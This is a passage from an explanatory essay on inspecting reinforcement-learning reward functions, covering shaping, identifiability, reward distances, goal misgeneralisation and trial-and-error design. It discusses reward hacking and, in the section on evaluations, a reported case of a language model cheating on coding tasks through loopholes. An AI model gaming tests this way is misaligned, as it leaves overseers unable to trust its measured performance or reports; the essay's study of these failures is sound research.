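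Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Shaping in this broad sense means rewarding the agent for behaviour that usually goes with success. Several papers penalised leaving the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes or steering anything but straight ahead. A reader is likely to approve of such terms because they describe careful driving. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team reported a side effect of this kind when its racing car failed to take the best line, partly because the reward kept it near the middle of the track.

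The way researchers design rewards helps explain how rewards that rank crashes so highly were published. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This procedure catches a reward that produces terrible driving in the test setting, but it doesn't test how the reward ranks trajectories that the trained agent never chooses between.

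### Numbers outside the formula

Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. They had to contact the other nine papers' authors for details. An inspector who has only the reward formula is missing numbers that can change the preference ordering over courses of action.

The time limit can change which action the intersection reward favours without any change to the formula. The limit was 20 seconds when the view was clear and 60 seconds when something blocked it. With the longer limit, staying put for the full time incurs a total penalty of 3 instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point falls to p = 0.65, so setting off scores better on average even when about one attempt in three ends in a crash. The longer limit therefore doubles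 the crash risk at which setting off still has the higher expected reward, and it applies at the intersections where the car can see less.

Discounting can matter even more. Knox and colleagues left it out of their calculations, as is usual for tasks that come to an end, but nearly all the papers used it in training, most often with γ = 0.99. If the car in the running example drives at 60 km/h, with ten steps per second, a crash halfway through the trip happens 30 seconds, or 300 steps, after the start. Its penalty, discounted to the start, is about 5% of c, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The reward for progress before the crash shrinks much less, from 5 to about 1.6, because some of it comes early. The value of c at which crashing halfway is worth the same as staying parked therefore rises from 5 to about 32. CIRL used γ = 0.9, under which a collision three seconds away counts for about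 4% of its stated penalty.

### Terms that are not there

The calculations so far can't reveal a missing term, because a return adds up only the terms in the formula. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier observation by Amodei and colleagues that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. A driving reward that counts progress but not comfort has no penalty for hard braking, and training may produce a lot of it.

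Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward might cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside. The running example covers two. A reader can quickly find the omissions by comparing the formula with this list, but without it they would see two sensible terms and no sign that anything is missing.

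An inspector can look for gaps in a reward function by imagining two trips with the same return and asking whether anyone would prefer one of them. For example, a safe 1 km drive has a return of 10 whether the car runs three red lights or stops at all of them. The inspector will find this gap only if they think of red lights, so the method still depends on what they know about driving.

The same method can uncover a fault that adding a term would not obviously fix. For example, one car might always stop halfway and put its passenger out, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The driving reward gives both an average return of 5. Knox and colleagues, who use this example against a similar progress term, say they would prefer the car that cancels. The progress term is visible in the expression and accurately named, but it values every metre equally,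 when most of the value to a passenger comes with arrival.

Once the missing terms are added, they also have to be weighed against each other, and Knox and colleagues suggest doing this by converting everything into money. In the running example, if a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, c = 1,000,000 values a collision at $100,000. That might be too much for a scraped bollard, but it is far less than the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. Converting to money makes it clear that a single constant can't represent both minor and fatal collisions.

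### Strange numbers that change nothing

The rewards discussed so far look sensible but rank trajectories badly. An inspector can also wrongly reject a reward that looks absurd but ranks trajectories correctly.

Potential-based shaping can produce such a reward. This narrower kind of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s, and leaves the best policies unchanged. Consider a task with a start state s₀, a middle state s₁ and an end. Moving from s₀ to s₁ earns 0, and moving from s₁ to the end earns 1. The agent can also quit, going straight from s₀ to the end for 0.5. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(s₀) = 5, Φ(s₁) = −2 and Φ(end) = 0.

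| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − 5 = −6.8 |
| s₁ to end | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = 3 |
| s₀ to end (quit) | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4.5 |

Shaping doesn't change which course of action is better, even though the shaped reward seems to punish the agent more for starting the task than for giving up. Going through s₁ originally returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and after shaping it returns −6.8 + 0.9 × 3 = −4.1. The return from quitting falls from 0.5 to −4.5. Both returns fall by exactly 5, which is Φ(s₀), so going through s₁ is still better by 0.4.

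The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. The first step adds 0.9 × Φ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), which is also discounted by 0.9. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer trajectory. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and the final state's discounted potential, which is zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) can't change which policy is best.

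This holds only if Φ depends on the state alone and the shaping uses the same γ as the return. If the task ends, the potential of every end state must also be zero. With Φ(end) = 10 in the example, going through s₁ would return 4.0 and quitting would return 4.5, so the agent should quit. In a task that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

Even adding a constant to every reward can violate these conditions. Subtracting 1 at each step lowers the return of the route through s₁, which has two steps, more than that of quitting, which has one. The returns become −1.0 and −0.5, making quitting the better choice. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would affect all trajectories equally.

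In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) treat two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, regardless of how actions change the state. Gleave and colleagues note from earlier work that for any other kind of added term, there is some reward and some environment where none of the original best policies remains optimal. Lane-centring bonuses and similar terms in the driving papers came with no guarantee that they would preserve the best policies.

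Equivalence is one reason wrong-looking outputs are weak evidence against a reward. Rewards can also differ in ways that happen not to matter in a particular environment, as with Michaud and colleagues' two-goal network, whose outputs were badly wrong but whose agents did well.

### What human data cannot settle

A fitting procedure might add random potentials that a person writing a reward by hand rarely would, because the versions with and without them may fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of human data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. In the table, a "noisy" person makes mistakes, but less often when more is at stake.

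| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Anything that leaves the best actions the same |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided between the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
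| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |
| Choices between gambles over trajectories | Scale, shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

Noisy comparisons give more information than perfect ones. If someone picks drive A over drive B 99% of the time and drive C over drive D only 60% of the time, the percentages show that the difference in reward is larger between A and B than between C and D. If the person never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only how the drives rank.

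In the running example, ranking the three one-kilometre trips does not determine c. A person will rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, and every c above 5 fits that ranking. This includes c = 6, at which a collision every 600 metres is acceptable, and c = 1,000,000. To narrow down c, the person would have to judge much longer drives that end in a crash, or say what risk of crashing they would accept.

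Demonstrations have a different limitation. Suppose that pulling out at a certain junction leads to a collision one time in ten. One reward subtracts 10 for a collision there, and another subtracts 1 whenever the car pulls out, whether or not it collides. Both subtract 1 on average, so no number of demonstrations at that junction can distinguish them. In heavy rain, when three attempts in ten end in a collision, the first reward subtracts 3 on average, while the second still subtracts 1.

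Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a method doesn't determine how reward is divided among an action's possible results. If those results have different probabilities in a new environment, the average learned reward for that action can take essentially any value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as R(s, a, s′) does.

The ambiguity is often harmless. Most of these data sources determine the reward well enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, which is enough if the agent will only work there. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only a ranking, and choosing between risky actions requires more than that. The ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent learns the order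 A, C, B. It correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three.

Demonstrations can't distinguish the two junction rewards, but a person can do so at once because one of them refers to collisions. This is a good argument for reading a learned reward, since the reader brings in knowledge that the data didn't contain. Reading helps little with shaping, where the reader's sense of what looks natural is a poor guide. The reward trees that Bewley and colleagues fitted to comparisons of whole trajectories may have this problem too, because an implausible number in a leaf could be an error or part of a pattern that cancels over a full trajectory.

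These results assume unlimited data from people whose mistakes fit the model exactly. Real data sets are small and real people's mistakes fit the model less closely, so a learned reward will also contain ordinary errors.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If equivalent rewards can look completely different, comparing them number by number is useless. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores the differences that don't matter. It first rewrites each reward in a standard form:

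C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Any potential in R also appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. In the example without the option to quit, if every other pair of states has a reward of 0 before shaping and the averages weight all three states equally, the original rewards of 0 and 1 become 0.2 and about 0.57. The shaped rewards of −6.8 and 3 become the same two values.

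EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the rewards rise and fall together perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. Because correlation does not depend on scale, doubling every reward leaves the distance unchanged.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The limit is

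16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K grows if the chosen steps under-represent those that the best policies take. With γ = 0.99 the distance gets multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so only a very small distance promises much.

The standard form also has a practical weakness, because it averages over pairs of states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which relies on more realistic steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrate the scale of the problem with a grid of 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between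 squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They find that both EPIC and DARD perform worse when few steps have been sampled, and they offer a more robust alternative.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raise a more basic objection, that EPIC's guarantee measures regret on the wrong scale. A reward can contain large numbers and still give the best and worst policies nearly equal returns. Following the worst policy would then look like a minor loss compared with the size of the numbers. STARC distances ignore differences in potential-based shaping, in how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes, and in scale. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. It bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret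 and a large one means that some choice between policies would lead to high regret.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, and the results were less accurate. The estimate was about 0.9 for a reward and its shaped version, whose true distance is 0, and about 1.7 for a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, which is enough to rank several candidates but not to conclude that any of them is close to the true reward.

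All these distances compare two rewards, but an inspector usually has only one. The other is whatever people want, which hasn't been written down as a function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in a large cluster that agrees. This would help against errors peculiar to one method, but methods trained on the same misleading recordings could easily make the same mistake.

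Another of their suggestions suits readable rewards better. If a reward that people have inspected is very close to one they can't read, the regret limit extends some of the assurance from that inspection to the unreadable reward. An engineer could study a decision tree and measure how far it is from the neural network that will train the agent. The engineer would still need other evidence that the tree is right, such as people's own rankings of trajectories.

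### Rewriting a reward before reading it

Jenner and Gleave use equivalence to make rewards easier to read. Many rewards produce the same best policies, so an inspector can look at the simplest of them. Their method keeps the original reward and searches for a potential that makes the shaped version as simple as possible.

They try two measures of simplicity. One favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps, so that a reader has few steps to think about. The other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow the trend.

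For the small task with the option to quit, one can search by hand for rewards close to zero. The shaped rewards were −6.8, 3 and −4.5. One of the equivalent rewards with the smallest total size subtracts 0.4 for quitting and gives 0 for everything else. This is easier to read than even the original because it directly shows the reward's only preference, which is that quitting is worse by 0.4.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on grids of 100 squares. When they used shaping to disguise a simple reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal, the method recovered something close to the original, even when the shaping was random. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons remained hard to read on the grids. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, learned rewards became clearly simpler but stayed noisy.

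Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise is probably real error in the learned reward. If the learned reward were only a simple true reward written in a more complicated form, their method should have been able to simplify it, as it did in the other tests. They based this conclusion, and their view that the rewritten rewards are easier to understand, on looking at plots, and they didn't test other readers.

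One reason to value a readable reward is that the agent trains on the same expression that people inspect. Rewriting removes this advantage, because the inspector then reads one reward while the agent trains on another. The two have the same best policies, but Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find, so training on one might produce different behaviour from training on the other. Training on the rewritten version would remove the mismatch, but a reward that is zero almost everywhere gives an agent very little to learn from.

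## Why a correct reward does not settle how the trained agent behaves

An inspector who has worked out how a reward function ranks courses of action, and who agrees with the ranking, knows only what training will push the agent towards. The trained agent's behavior also depends on what its environment makes possible, how far training gets, and how what it learned carries over to situations that training left out.

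### Finding the best policy

Anyone can read the reward in chess, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows the best policy for it. A reward function sets a planning problem, so a person can understand the function without knowing what behavior would maximize it.

The hunger-and-thirst game is far smaller. The agent can be on any of 16 squares, hungry or not and thirsty or not, which makes 64 situations. It has six actions in each, so there are 6⁶⁴, or about 10⁵⁰, fixed rules for choosing actions. A computer can avoid trying them all by starting from the last step and working backwards, computing what each situation is worth from the situations that can follow it. But this calculation needs the positions of the walls and the 10% chance of becoming thirsty, which aren't in the reward. Nobody can do it in their head while reading the reward, and even a computer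 can't do it exactly for a car in real traffic.

A person can sometimes predict where an agent will end up without working out its plan. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he confidently predicts that the car will arrive at the airport. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there.

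A related essay, *Vingean uncertainty*, makes the point with Deep Blue, a chess computer. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and someone builds a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any one turn, you expect the same moves with the same probabilities from both players. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because you know Deep Blue is good at choosing moves that lead to wins. The contrast disappears in very simple games, where people know the best play and can predict the moves as well as the outcome.

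Michaud and colleagues quote the airport passage as a reason to inspect rewards as well as policies. They expect rewards to become easier to understand than policies as agents improve, because an objective can stay simple while the means of achieving it become more complicated. If they are right, someone who reads a capable agent's reward could foresee the result without being able to follow any of its actions.

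A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that this is an ordinary fact about control systems. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on. That seems right, though the prediction can fail, for example if the sensor is next to the radiator or the boiler is too small for the house.

With a trained agent, each of Yudkowsky's conditions needs evidence. Also, unlike an airport, which is one place, "the highest available total of 0.01 · d − c · k" could describe many kinds of driving. Someone who knows only that an agent is very good at earning reward can predict a high return, but may not be able to picture the behaviour that produces it.

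### An error on one step in a thousand

A small error in a reward can cause large regret, which is the true return an agent loses by not following the best policy. Suppose a learned driving reward gives 0.01 per metre but measures distance by counting wheel turns. The recordings contain no collisions. On 99.9% of the recorded steps, the tyres grip and the car advances 2 metres. On the other 0.1%, the car is stuck on ice and its spinning wheels register 5 metres.

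| | Tyres grip | Wheels spin on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded steps | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| True reward per step | 0.02 | 0 |
| Learned reward per step | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The average error on the recordings is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per step, or about 0.25% of the average reward. The learned reward would pass almost any accuracy test on steps from the same recordings.

Now an agent trains on it in shifts of 10,000 steps, with a patch of ice 100 steps from the start.

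| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drive normally and avoid the ice | 200 | 200 |
| Drive to the ice and stay there | 497 | 2 |

The best policy for the learned reward spends 99% of its time on the ice and has a regret of 198 out of a possible 200. It visits the faulty steps 990 times as often as they appear in the recordings, so its average error per step is 990 times as large.

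Researchers call this relationship between the data and the policy's behaviour coverage. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a limit on regret for language models whose training includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The return includes the penalty. The variance measures how much the reward's error varies across the labelled data. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often a trained model would give an answer to how often that answer appears in the data, across the models that would result from the learned reward, the true reward and every blend of the two. In the other direction, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when learning from a fixed data set,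 worst-case regret must grow with both reward error and poor coverage.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a simple model of the problem. Take a language model that gives a bad answer one time in 1,000. A good answer deserves 0 and a bad one −1, but the learned reward mistakenly gives bad answers +1. Training multiplies the odds of each answer by e raised to the power β × reward, so the share of bad answers becomes

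0.001 · e^β / (0.999 + 0.001 · e^β)

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

Checking more of the model's ordinary answers is a slow way to find the fault. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad answers, and each human label corrects the reward only for the labeled answer. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even after 70,000 labels on the original model's answers, there would still be a 95% chance that more than 70% of the trained model's answers are bad at β = 10. If people instead label answers that training could plausibly make common, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad answer with 95% probability. To choose these answers, the method assumes that the true reward is close to the learned one, which the researchers concede typically can't be verified.

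A reader has an advantage here over an accuracy test. Someone who sees "distance = wheel turns × circumference" may think of ice, where wheels can spin without covering distance, even if ice was rare in the recordings. But the reader has to look for the situations where the reward is highest, which may not be the ones the agent has usually been in.

### More training on the same formula

An agent trained only briefly on the wheel-turn reward may drive well because it has not yet found the ice. With more training, it finds the ice and drives badly, although the formula an inspector would read has not changed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a wide range of environments, where optimising an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowered the true reward.

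*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking so that it requires the written reward to correlate with the true one under some ordinary policy. In its traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy that hacks the speed reward produces longer commutes than typical human drivers do.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward unhackable if raising its return can never lower the true return, and they prove that almost no incomplete reward meets this definition. If the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose at random, a reward is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank all policies alike. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each step. If two rewards weight the steps differently, some change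 in the agent's behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, though training may never find it.

How much a rare error matters therefore depends on the training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward. It proves that an error has little effect if it concerns only answers that the model rarely gives at first and training is short. The first rows of the table above show the same thing. But the maximum initial probability that the guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee gives no reassurance about long runs.

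Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in a reward help training. Suppose a model often gives a mediocre answer and seldom gives an excellent one. A correct reward gives the mediocre answer some credit, so training makes that answer more common, and progress can stall for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low can get the model to the excellent one sooner. Partial credit can therefore do harm if the model starts out much more likely to be partly right than fully right.

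Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, they weighted a reward model's ranking mistakes by how much each was expected to harm training. The weighted scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes they still predicted it poorly.

Even a perfectly accurate reward can train a model poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward varies little across the model's current answers. For example, a reward of 0.501 for good answers and 0.500 for bad ones ranks them perfectly but gives the training algorithm almost no signal. Because the variation depends on the model's current answers, the same reward can train one model well and another poorly.

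### The coin at the end of the level

In all those cases, the agent fails to earn the true reward during training or trains on a faulty one. An agent can also train successfully on a correct reward and then go wrong in a different setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin.

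In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it were optimising a different reward. An agent that falls into a pit there has lost its abilities instead, which is usually less dangerous because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident.

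An inspector would have been right to approve "10 for the coin, otherwise 0". But on the training levels, "10 for reaching the right-hand wall" would have given the same reward at the same moments, so nothing in training favoured the coin over the wall. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or yields reward more often.

Their other experiments produced variations on this:

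- In a maze with cheese always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner, and went there when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer meant "yellow" or "line", and the reward had never had to distinguish them.
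- In a third game, opening chests earned reward and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went on collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims to have solved the problem without varying the training levels, but its agent kept learning in the new levels, although it received no reward there.

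These remedies work when somebody knows which two things always went together in training. In CoinRun, the researchers set up that pairing themselves. A large training environment may contain thousands of such pairings, and the reward function doesn't list them.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for choosing moves into the program, which applies it on every turn. The CoinRun agent is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs moves, with no such criterion written into it. During training, an algorithm used the reward to adjust the network's weights, but the trained agent runs without the reward. On this view, a reward function is a tool for shaping an agent, not a description of what the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who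 care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In their experiments, the two learned different substitutes for the coin, so it isn't clear that the agent had a single goal. The actor did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

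One reply is that the distinction makes no difference where training was thorough, because an agent that earns the reward in every kind of situation it will face behaves as though the reward were its goal, even if it isn't. Results from the varied CoinRun levels support this. But the inspector must still show that training covered every kind of situation that matters, and reading the reward cannot show that.

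Some agents do use the reward when they act. A planner can search through possible futures and score each one with the written formula, as Deep Blue did with chess positions. Reading the formula then tells us the criterion the agent uses to choose, so the airport argument applies much more strongly. The planner can still go wrong if its model of the world is poor, like the friend who doesn't know the city.

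The evolution analogy is also limited because designers, unlike evolution, can look for a substitute goal and change the training to remove it, for example by adding a few levels with the coin in a different place. How often they would find such a goal in a complicated agent is an open question.

### The same reward in different hands

Designers also choose the training procedure, treated as fixed so far, and they often choose it together with the reward. Knox and colleagues found that all eight driving teams that described their methods had tuned their rewards by trial and error, but knew of no research on how this affects the rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then studied the effect in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

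The researchers tested 5,196 rewards in the hunger-and-thirst game, where a reward consists of four numbers. They trained agents with different discount factors, learning rates (how much each experience changes the agent) and algorithms, and always measured performance by counting the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Some rewards did well in one setting and badly in another, and the performance rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated.

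A small calculation shows how the discount factor can do this. An agent can take 1 point now or walk for ten steps to collect 5. With the three values of γ that Booth and colleagues used, the 5 points are worth the following at the start:

| γ | Value of 5 points, ten steps away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5 | Walk |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | Take 1 point now |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | Take 1 point now |

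The discount factor changes the best policy here. The learning rate and the algorithm don't change it, but they affect whether the agent learns a policy close to it.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the same game. Each expert chose an algorithm, its settings and the four numbers, and could revise them after seeing results. Sixty-eight per cent overfitted their rewards, meaning the reward suited the expert's own algorithm or settings but did worse than an alternative across a wider range of them. In 53% of cases, the reward failed to encode the task, because even a perfect agent would have behaved in a way the expert clearly didn't want.

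The second figure concerns faults in the reward itself, which an inspector could in principle find. Booth and colleagues trace many of these faults to experts treating each number as a grade for how good a situation was, while the algorithm adds up the numbers over the whole run. A reviewer who reads the four numbers as grades will probably approve the same mistakes. The overfitting is harder to catch by reading the reward, because it also depends on the algorithm, which the reward does not describe.

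The experiment used one small game, where the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. Richer rewards give designers more opportunities to fit the reward to an algorithm by accident, though this study doesn't show how often that happens.

### Automated trial and error

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellowship programme, compares six systems that, like Eureka, have a model write and revise reward code. In one round shown in the paper, Eureka wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the system's checks before training, but the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

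The researchers also tested 30 design choices for such systems and found that only four clearly helped. Many of their own ideas made little difference. This gives some reason to doubt that experts can tell how well agents will learn by reading a reward or a plan for revising it.

They then checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched recordings of trained agents and rated whether each had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. The scores came from human-written "reference rewards" supplied with the simulated tasks. In the tasks where a humanoid robot walked or crawled, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the simulated arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons,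 roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Two raters who also wrote the paper are a weak panel, and they agreed only moderately on naturalness across all the tasks (a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.83 for completion). But the humanoid result doesn't depend on fine judgments, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for those tasks were zero.

### When the agent games an evaluation

Shang and colleagues note that the tests used as "verifiable" rewards for code are inherently incomplete. The clearest recent case of a language-model agent exploiting such gaps comes from an evaluation, where the score measures a finished model rather than training it.

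In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected the model cheating, by breaking the rules or using loopholes, more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

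The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide range. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, so it was not fully independent.

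The first and last estimates differ by a factor of about 24, even though the model's behaviour was the same in both. If a developer trained a model on similar tasks and rewarded every apparent success, the model would earn full reward whenever it exploited a loophole undetected. But METR's evaluation can't show that this is how Sol came to cheat, because it tested only the finished model.

The case also bears on whether agents pursue reward. A model that looks for loopholes in a test behaves as though the score were its goal. However, training that often rewarded loopholes could also produce a habit of using them, without the model representing a score at all. Both explanations fit the cheating, but they may predict different behaviour when nothing is being scored.

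### Bad objective or bad learning

If a trained agent behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Michaud and colleagues point out that an engineer often can't tell which by watching the agent. The engineer can find out by examining the reward directly, which is a good reason to examine it even though doing so doesn't predict behaviour.

| | Reward is right | Reward is wrong |
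|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves well | CoinRun agent on its training levels | Grid agents whose learned reward had the wrong values but still favoured reaching a goal |
| Agent behaves badly | CoinRun agent when the coin moves | Humanoid that scores well for walking without walking normally |

Watching the agent shows which row it is in, but the repair depends on the column. Raising the coin's reward from 10 to 100 would not help the CoinRun agent, because the coin would still be next to the wall in every training level. A better learning algorithm would not help the humanoid, and might find even stranger ways to score. Google DeepMind (2020) makes the same division when it discusses specification gaming, its term for exploiting loopholes in a task's specification. In its view, an algorithm that finds a loophole is working as intended, and the fault lies in the specification.

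People also can't always tell from a video whether an agent has completed its task. In the iterative design study, human ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for the humanoid (0.26). The researchers suggest that success in the harder tasks depends on things that are hard to see in a video, such as contact force or exact speed. People can, however, check whether the reward depends on force by reading its code.

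The same study also tested a reward without training anything. The researchers suspected that the humanoid's reward was causing the trained agents' strange policies, but the learning algorithm could also have been the cause. So they wrote two policies by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained agents. Since these policies involved no learning, the fault had to be in the reward. An inspector who suspects a loophole can run the same test if someone has thought of the exploit and it is simple enough to write by hand.

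## Testing a reward against human judgments

A hand-written policy tests a reward for one suspected exploit. A more general test doesn't require suspecting a particular exploit. A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and ranking them by their returns should give the same order. This test uses only the reward's outputs, so it works as well on a neural network as on a formula.

### Scoring the agreement

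Muslimani and colleagues call their measure of agreement the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the alignment score that helped their participants choose the better of two reward functions. They took the formula from Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The person can also rank gambles and leave some pairs unjudged.

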